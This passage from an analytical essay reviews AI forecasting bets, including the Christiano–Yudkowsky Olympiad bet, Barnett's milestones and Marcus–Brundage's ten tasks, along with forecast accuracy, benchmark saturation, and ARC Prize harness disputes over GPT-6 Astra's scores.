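Forecasters therefore had to predict when the slowest criterion would be met, and they disagreed about which one it was. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it is the only one in which somebody actively tries to make the machine fail. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on a personal website, says the slowest is *Montezuma's Revenge* and considers the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020. A criterion can also delay resolution because nobody runs the test. Metaculus accepts a confident statement from a developer in place of a demonstration, but developers have little reason to try their newest model on a 1980s video game under these limits.

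The median forecast has moved in both directions. In June 2022, when 497 people had made predictions, it was October 2028, according to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*. By the end of August 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) was 19 April 2027, with half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. The median was 17 October 2027 two months later and August 2028 by late July 2026.

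In the summer of 2026, forecasters gave nearly the same date as they had four years earlier, although language models had improved enormously in that time. The median doesn't show whether they thought progress toward general AI had been slower than people expected in 2025, or only that nobody was in a hurry to complete the remaining tests.

The choice of criteria alone can change the forecast date by years. Metaculus has a second, harder question, which requires a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, high scores on exam and programming benchmarks, and a robot that can assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari. In June 2022 the median forecast for this question was April 2038, almost a decade after the median for the easier question.

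### A Mathematical Olympiad gold medal by 2025

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both work on the risks of advanced AI but disagree about how it will arrive. Christiano has argued that progress will be fairly smooth and that people will see it coming, while Yudkowsky has argued that the change will be more abrupt. In November 2021 they looked for an event to which they gave different odds and found one in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

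Christiano set out the terms early in 2022. In at least one Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold under the time limits of an existing proposal, the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem under the same conditions.

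He then stated how much credit each result should earn. Suppose an observer trusts the two men equally at the start. After the result, the observer multiplies the trust in each by the probability he had given to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's would become

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

This is a gain of one bit, since log₂ 2 = 1. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would become

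(1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 1.10

which is about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he had given the higher probability to an event that both thought unlikely.

Christiano also said that a silver or bronze medal would not change his view, because he thought those results much more likely, perhaps 20%. If an AI won gold in some years without solving the hardest problems, he would update toward Yudkowsky's view, but by less.

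One reader objected that doubling anyone's weight over a single question was far too much, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano replied that the larger numbers followed from treating the forecasts as bets, but he agreed that neither man had thought about the Olympiad very carefully. Before the result was known, he moved the weights to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

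Another reader, who had won a silver medal at the 2016 Olympiad and sat on the jury of a similar contest, doubted that gold was a good measure of a machine's mathematical ability. A program can solve most Olympiad geometry problems by converting them to algebra and calculating, a method far too slow for a student. In 2015 the five easiest problems included two such geometry problems, a fairly mechanical equation in whole numbers and another about functions. A set of specialised solvers might have scored 35 points that year without making any progress on the sixth problem. Christiano accepted much of this. He had raised his estimate for gold because the problems in some years suit machines, and he thought the hardest problem was a better test, though also a noisy one.

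In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42, which is gold-medal standard. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger that checks well-known predictions, counts the forecast of a gold medal by 2025 as correct. When the first reports of gold-level results appeared, people following the bet disagreed about whether the results met its exact terms. One thought the results did not count yet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, while another thought they were enough to show that the capability existed by the end of 2025. A prediction market on the question rose to 93%.

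The medal supported Yudkowsky's forecast, but it was much weaker evidence about whether AI progress is smooth or abrupt. An AI could reach gold earlier than Christiano expected because of a sudden jump, or because progress was steady and he had misjudged its rate or the difficulty of the problems. Christiano had specified how much credit Yudkowsky should get, but a doubling of trust doesn't identify which part of Yudkowsky's view was right. One reader of the exchange wrote of having "lost track" of the two men's underlying disagreement.

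### Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones

In April 2022 an essay on the forum LessWrong claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years, and called on the leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu responded with seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of the milestones would happen by 1 January 2026. Alternatively, they offered the same bet with a deadline of 1 January 2030, with the other side risking $3 to win $1.

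The table gives the terms, with what Matthew Barnett later wrote about each:

| Milestone | Terms | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | Over 80% on every task | Guessing already gives 25%, and scores were heading above 90% |
| A very large training run | Over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent | The existing trend would reach this if it continued |
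| MATH, competition problems | Over 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| APPS, programming problems | Over 80% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt, passing every test | Some wrong programs pass the tests |
| Mathematical Olympiad | Gold on Christiano's terms, open-source or not | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| Dishwashing robot | Handles the dishes with under 1% errors, in less than 120% of human time | Probably still a good prediction |
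| Tesla's self-driving | Less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Many people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. One staked $500 against Barnett's $500 on the 2026 date, and the other staked $1,500 against his $500 on 2030. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 bet, but he took it because at those odds any chance of winning above 25% would make it profitable on average.

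He soon became less confident about the 2026 bet too. When a new system did very well on MATH that summer, he downloaded the dataset and read the problems for the first time, having relied until then on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. The previous record, 6.9%, came from a version of the fairly small GPT-2, so the score had been low partly because nobody had tried anything larger. He put his chance of winning the bet at about 50%. In November he thought he would probably lose, and on 16 March 2023 he conceded. Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December.

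Barnett conceded nearly three years early because he expected the scores to meet the terms. The best MATH score in June 2023 was still 69.6%, well short of 90%. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, but that was an average, and the terms required more than 80% on every task. Barnett wrote that he was shocked not to have noticed the poor reasoning behind almost every prediction. One reader disputed that the milestones were easy, pointing out that ordinary people average about 35% on MMLU and that GPT-3 had scored about 45%.

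It was much less clear what the concession showed about the original essay. A reader argued that the bet had tested whether dangerous AI was three to seven years away, so Barnett should now believe that it was. Barnett disagreed. He said that in two years his median date for AGI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. He thought AI could do well on benchmarks long before it reshaped the economy, because regulation, wars and other things might cause delays.

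Barnett could fairly point out that he had said this in April 2022, before he had a loss to excuse. But he said it in the comments, not in the terms, and the offer presented the milestones as a challenge to the essay's claim. If he had won, his supporters could have treated the result as evidence against short timelines, but when he lost, he gave up only part of his view. Much of the ambiguity would have been removed if the terms had stated what reaching two or more milestones would mean for the essay's claim.

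Readers also noticed that the odds did not fit the disagreement. Somebody who accepted the 2030 bet needed at least a 75% chance of two milestones to break even. The essay had given just over 30% to something more extreme, so its author could decline the bet and still stand by the claim. Refusals were also weak evidence because a person who expects a catastrophe before 2030 has little use for money that arrives in 2030. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a separate bet on the end of the world, in which Caplan paid at the start and Yudkowsky would pay him back with winnings if the world still existed on 1 January 2030.

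### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, had been proposing tests of general intelligence for some years. Transpolitica lists five of his from 2022, which included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. On 30 December 2024 he agreed a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet would not depend on hardware, and listed ten others:

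1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Read a new novel and answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
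6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or from talking to a non-expert.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, also nearly alone.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also nearly alone.
10. Turn mathematical proofs from the published literature into a form that a computer can verify.

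If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Taken as a wager, Brundage needs a chance of success above

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

to favour the bet. Both men have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so only the choice of charity is at risk. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, which they set to match Brundage's.

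AI can fail only two tasks, so even if it does everything else, it must still produce at least one of the prize-winning book, the screenplay and the Nobel-level discovery. One reader commented that those three went well beyond what he would expect of AGI, and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

Whether writing is "Pulitzer-caliber" depends heavily on the judges. According to Transpolitica, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. Anyone could check the chess prediction in 1967, but the music prediction, like the Pulitzer standard, depended on whom one asked. Marcus and Brundage left such questions to a panel that both sides would have to accept, with months to decide and freedom to consult anyone. The panel is supposed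 to judge what was technically feasible with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can therefore count even if no company attempted it, although ten completely separate systems would not count.

Marcus and Brundage made the mathematics task more precise after it was published. Ernest Davis, one of the designers of the Winograd challenge, had first framed it, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about its structure. After the two discussed it, Marcus and Brundage required the system to convert 20 papers from different areas, all of them correctly. They also limited the papers to those that build on mathematics already available in computer-readable form, or within a few extra pages of it.

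The two men also agreed in writing that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" part of artificial general intelligence. If Marcus loses the bet, he therefore can't easily dispute what the result means, as he might have if he had agreed only to the tasks. But they did not say what seven out of ten would show, or whether a success in 2028 would prove Brundage right about everything but the date, so they could still disagree about both.

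The bet is open until the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged him correct, while allowing that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. That judgment was one person's opinion, not a ruling by the panel, and it doesn't cover the models released in 2026, so it can't be read as a sign that Brundage will lose.

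### Disputes over the wording

Forecasters can disagree about which results count even when a benchmark has a fixed answer key. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The best score without such help was 69.6%. People forecasting MATH on Metaculus then disagreed about which figure applied, because the question did not mention calculators. Somebody had ruled them out in a comment early in 2022, but a forecaster could easily have missed it.

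The argument for excluding tools was that the human scores came from people without calculators, and that many competition problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possible answers. The argument for allowing them was that a machine's arithmetic and reasoning run on the same hardware, and that someone worried about what AI can do has no reason to take its tools away. Both positions are sensible, but a test with tools measures different abilities from a test without them. Barnett and Besiroglu avoided this dispute by writing the no-calculator rule into their terms.

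Some forecasts have no answer key and must be scored by judgement. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes one forecaster's ten predictions for the year, five at about 80% probability and five at about 20%. One of the 80% predictions was that an AI with only generic software around it would play *Pokémon*, or a game of similar difficulty, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* for the first time, in about 112,000 steps. Whoever scores the forecast has to decide whether finishing is enough or whether a ten-year-old would have finished sooner. The forecaster left much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which is convenient but means that AI systems are judging a question about AI.

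A forecast can also become impossible to judge when the measure it depends on is discontinued. Respondents to one survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from AI persuasion during 2025. In April the company removed persuasion from its framework, so nobody could say which respondents were right.

### How the forecasts fared

A forecasting tournament can show whether forecasters as a group err in the same direction, whereas a bet usually tests only two people. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU for each June from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, far below the actual score of 50.3%.

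Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. Each forecast was a probability distribution, so he could check where the result fell within it. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at his 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better. Forecasters on another site, Hypermind, did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where nearly all of their distribution lay far below the result. Steinhardt had warned in 2022 that their MMLU median of 72.5% was too low, because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

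Because he had written down his reasons, he could also check whether they were correct. He had expected MATH scores to rise through better training and prompting, and they mostly did, but he had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. Checking the reasons tests a forecaster's understanding better than the score alone, though two questions are a small sample and his breakdown of the 18-point gain is itself a guess.

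In 2022 Karger and colleagues ran a tournament that compared AI experts' forecasts of 2024 benchmark scores with those of superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records on other subjects. In their first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024, apparently because many had missed a July 2022 result that raised the record from 7% to 50%. The score passed 55% a year early. The experts did better, though Steinhardt thought they were overconfident about how high the scores might go.

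*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked beyond these two benchmarks to 111 questions, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. For each of the 69, Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the true value fell. If forecasters had no bias, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and overall they roughly were. But when he split the questions by subject, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, but by no more than chance could explain.

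The two errors cancelled out in the total. Prieto thought they might mean that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but he had doubts. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work, and paper counts over a few months depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also only slightly more accurate than one that spread the probability evenly over the whole range. Most of the questions were resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or soon after, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting since then.

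A survey about 2025 is more recent. A project called AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, and the research group Epoch AI compared them with what happened:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
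| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some had assumed that companies would not publish high Cybench scores, because the scores might make their models look dangerous. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They expected far more public concern about AI than there was.

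The revenue forecast had the largest error in dollar terms, partly because of the survey itself. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included an outdated number for OpenAI, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even from the corrected figure, the two- to threefold annual growth many people assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. This counts against Prieto's suggestion that the real world lags behind the benchmarks, at least for customer spending.

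People who took the survey mostly heard about it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Even this atypical group underestimated much of what happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports the same tendency over the following months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but experts, including Todd himself, also underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

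Other people who checked forecasts reached the opposite conclusion. Taylor found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The conclusions differ mainly because of how the forecasts were chosen. Taylor and the Ledger looked at notable public claims, which, as Taylor points out, are more likely to come from people who expect something dramatic. In tournaments, all participants answer the same questions, including those who expect little to happen. Todd's findings are consistent with both results, since he says the heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, usually by several months or a year.

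### When both sides expect the same score

The survey's respondents included people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 and people who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025, but the two groups' predictions were too similar for the results to show which group understood AI progress better. Their forecasts were about equally accurate overall, and the second group's slight advantage could easily be chance.

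Epoch AI suggests that the results separated them so poorly partly because people who expect AI to take decades to transform the world don't necessarily expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. They may think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do useful work. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who expects the transformation to take much longer. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks mean, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly without learning anything about which of them is right.

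A bet between two such people would need a subject on which their forecasts differ. Revenue seems a better subject than test scores because it reflects what customers will pay for, but the survey had not asked what any particular figure would be evidence of. Epoch AI took the unexpected $30.4 billion as a hint that AI might be even more important than enthusiasts thought. Someone who expects slow change could accept that figure and reply that it is still very small compared with the world economy.

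## Harder benchmarks and faster saturation, 2018 to 2026

The benchmarks in these bets and forecasts often quickly became too easy for AI systems. Researchers have responded by building harder tests, which have then become too easy as well. The published Winograd sentences stayed hard for programs for nine years, but the two best-known collections of language tests that followed each stayed hard for less than two.

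### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, released in April 2018, combined nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favourable. Researchers uploaded their systems' answers to a server that held the hidden labels and averaged the scores. The commonly quoted scores are about 70 for the best early system and 87.1 for people. By July 2019 a model called XLNet had scored 88.4.

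GLUE's creators had already released a replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. It had eight harder tasks, one of which used Winograd schemas. At release, Google's BERT scored about 70 and people scored 89.8. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 in January 2021, passing the human score about twenty months after the release.

Both human scores came from crowd workers with a little practice, so they are not an upper limit on what people can do. An average can also hide weaknesses. On SuperGLUE's Winograd task, people scored 100% and DeBERTa about 96%, but DeBERTa offset that gap with its scores on other tasks.

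MMLU, the collection of exam questions used in several of the forecasts, took over as a standard test and also became saturated. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) relays advice from Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark. Press considers a test already dead if the best model scores 80% at launch, and he advises designers to aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%.

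### A formula for saturation

A benchmark can remain useful after a system passes the human score, as long as it still separates the best systems from one another. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves human scores out of its definition of saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect, and stagnant if they are indistinguishable but far from that score.

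Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the uncertainty in that gap. For scores s₁ and s₅ on n questions,

SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

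The formula divides by the square root of n, where the usual standard error formula divides by n, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. The researchers did this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it means that the index can be high even when the top models are easy to tell apart. Suppose the top model scores 90% on 10,000 questions and the fifth scores 88%. The index is about 0.82, which is high. With the usual formula, the gap would be about 4.5 standard errors and the index would be practically zero.

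Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters by using the full number of questions instead. The benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also ignores how close scores are to the benchmark's ceiling, which is half of the definition. The researchers had no independent estimate of each ceiling, so they used the best score so far. On a test of 100 questions where the best model scores 25% and the fifth 15%, the index is 0.73, although the models are far from mastering the task.

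### What goes with saturation

The study covers 60 text benchmarks, most of which appeared in at least five reports by major AI developers. It rates 29 of them as highly saturated, including 14 as very highly saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

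In a joint analysis of all the properties, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. The effect of size follows partly from how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even if the models' scores stay the same.

Several other differences shrank or disappeared once the researchers accounted for the benchmarks' age. English-only benchmarks looked more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were on average 16 months older. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers, were also more saturated and also older. Multiple-choice benchmarks were not clearly more or less saturated than those where models wrote their own answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was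 ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but commercial models overtook it within months.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and those with hidden tests, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden tests, which is far too few to rule out that hiding helps. Even if hiding a test halved its chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would be saturated about a quarter of the time.

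The study's conclusion is also plausible because hiding the questions stops a model from learning the answers but can't stop it from becoming good at the task. The histories of ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, are better evidence of this than the four benchmarks in the study.

### The ARC Prize

ARC-AGI began in 2019 as a set of puzzles by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, who wanted to test how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the first grid might contain several coloured shapes and the second only the largest. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

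The ARC Prize, a contest on these puzzles that began in 2024, combines features of all three early models. It is held each year with a fixed date, like ImageNet's contest, and runs on Kaggle with a hidden final test. Like the Winograd contest, it has a pass mark, which is 85% for the grand prize. The organisers also added a limit on computing, which in 2025 was about $50 worth per submission. Entrants have to run their programs on Kaggle's machines without internet access, and winners have to publish their code.

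These conditions exclude commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on their makers' servers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest, tests those models separately on "semi-private" puzzles. The foundation does not publish these puzzles but has to send them to the companies' servers, so they are less secret than the contest's final test.

The best prize-winning entry of 2024 scored 53.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The second score was above the 85% required for the prize, but OpenAI had not entered o3 in the contest, and o3 could not have met its conditions.

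ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and kept the 85% mark. ARC Prize reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 contest, and that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. The grand prize went unclaimed. At about the same time, according to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026* (2026), the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, eleven times NVARC's cost.

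### The 85% mark falls

The foundation announced the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. Four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they shared a $150,000 bonus and that this ends the format that began in 2024. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered with the Fields Model Initiative, an Austrian non-profit project, came first out of 3,543 teams with 91.25%. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, says the system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

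The private test has 120 puzzles, so the standard error of Chen's score is about 2.6 points. Chen beat 85% by more than twice that, and three other teams also passed. More importantly, the rules kept entrants from sending each puzzle to a company's largest model or spending thousands of dollars on it, so neither explains the rise from 24% to 91% in a year. But entrants could use the open models that companies had released since 2025, so those companies deserve credit for part of the gain.

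| Test | Contest entries | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 53.5%, 2024 | 87.5%, December 2024; 98%, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, 2025; 91.25%, 2026 | 37.6%, December 2025; over 90%, July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 72.56%, 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9%, September 2026 |

The 98% on ARC-AGI-1 is ARC Prize's verified score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The July score on ARC-AGI-2 is from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. So commercial models reached the contest's pass mark on ARC-AGI-2 a few months before the contestants did. The two figures in the last cell come from the same model, and the difference between them caused an argument.

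### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In a game called cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a target picture. One action turns the container and another pours paint. To reproduce the picture, the player has to discover that the container's position determines where the paint goes, and turn the container before dipping it.

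The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had discovered by its fourth move that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but never combined the two facts. GPT-5.5 made a different kind of mistake in another game, which it mistook for the arcade game *Breakout*, and it wasted its moves on that theory.

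A player's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each completed level the score is

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²)

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A model gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count more than earlier ones.

A low score therefore does not show how many games a model finished. A model that completed every level but took about 3.6 times as many actions as a person would score 7.8%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, so Alberto's reading that Sol solved fewer than one game in ten may be wrong.

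Published accounts also define the human number differently. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it was the second-best result of ten first-time players. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, it is the median among the players who completed the level. The choice of definition can greatly affect a model's score. If the second-best player needs 20 actions, the median player 30 and a model 40, the model gets 25% on the first definition and 56% on the second.

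A change of this kind might explain why Claude Opus 4.6's launch score doubled from 0.25% in March to 0.50% in ARC Prize's revised paper in April. But the choice of baseline cannot explain the later gains. The best score was still below 1% in the spring. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 62.7% on 3 September, a little over five months after the test came out.

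### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses two features that OpenAI offers its customers. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history so the model can continue from it.

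| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

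OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. That was true of the adapter run at maximum effort, in which Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 99.9% figure then spread without mention of those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra's score on that harness, 62.7%, was the fair comparison.

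OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra existed. In July it ran GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two kinds of feature and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet replied that a harness could not be built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if the company reported them and the cost.

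The case for banning custom harnesses is quite strong. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a handwritten harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had done the part of the work that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

The Provider Adapter let the model retain its reasoning between moves, as human players do without trying, and nothing suggests that it contained strategies for the games. OpenAI can reasonably argue that erasing a model's reasoning after every move creates a handicap no person has. ARC Prize can reasonably reply that models from different companies can only be compared through a shared interface, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes.

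TNW's headline overstates the case by attributing the number to the harness and not the model. If the features alone were enough, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored far more than 38.3% with them. OpenAI measured that figure itself, so the comparison is not exact, but a gap of about 60 points suggests that the newer model contributed much of the improvement.

The two columns also show that saturation depends on both the test and the harness. With the adapter, all six settings score within about three points of one another, so the benchmark can hardly separate them. On the standard harness, they range from 17.5% to 62.7%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. According to Faisal, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the adapter by December.

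Contestants had to run open models on the contest's machines. One entry that won an early prize showed pictures of the game to Google's Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, and stored what it learned. Its author warned ARC Prize that results on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard scores. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, about 1.4 points ahead of Chen. That is higher than Astra's 62.7%, but contestants could design their programs for the contest, while Astra had to use the standard interface.

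### What the terms would have to include

Suppose two people had bet in April 2026 that an AI would score 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. By September one could have pointed to 99.9% and the other to 62.7%, and both figures came from the organisation that built the test. To settle the bet, the terms would have needed to specify more than a benchmark and a score:

- *What the model keeps between moves.* This alone separated Astra's two scores by 36 points at maximum effort.
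- *Which tools it may use.* In a third setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. It built programs to find routes and predict the movements of guards. The people in the human trial had nothing like that.
- *Who may write the surrounding software.* A rule could allow features open to all customers and exclude anything made for the benchmark, as Chollet suggested.
- *Which run counts.* The 99.9% is the best of six results. Someone who had named the maximum setting in advance would have got 98.6%.
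- *The human baseline.* The terms should say which people, how many and whether to take the median or one of the best.
- *Which set of tasks.* Public, semi-private and fully private games offer different protection against practice.
- *How much the run may cost.*

Nobody could have guessed in 2019 that storing hidden reasoning would matter so much. Anyone who declares a metric years ahead will probably overlook something similar, so the terms also need either a judge to decide such cases or a rule forbidding any feature not listed.

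### FrontierMath

FrontierMath's questions are secret, but one of the companies whose models it tests paid for them. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 with several hundred new problems written by professional mathematicians. Each problem has an answer, such as a large number, that a computer can check and that is very hard to guess. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who had lost the bet on seven milestones, were among the benchmark's authors. The best models solved under 2% of the problems at first.

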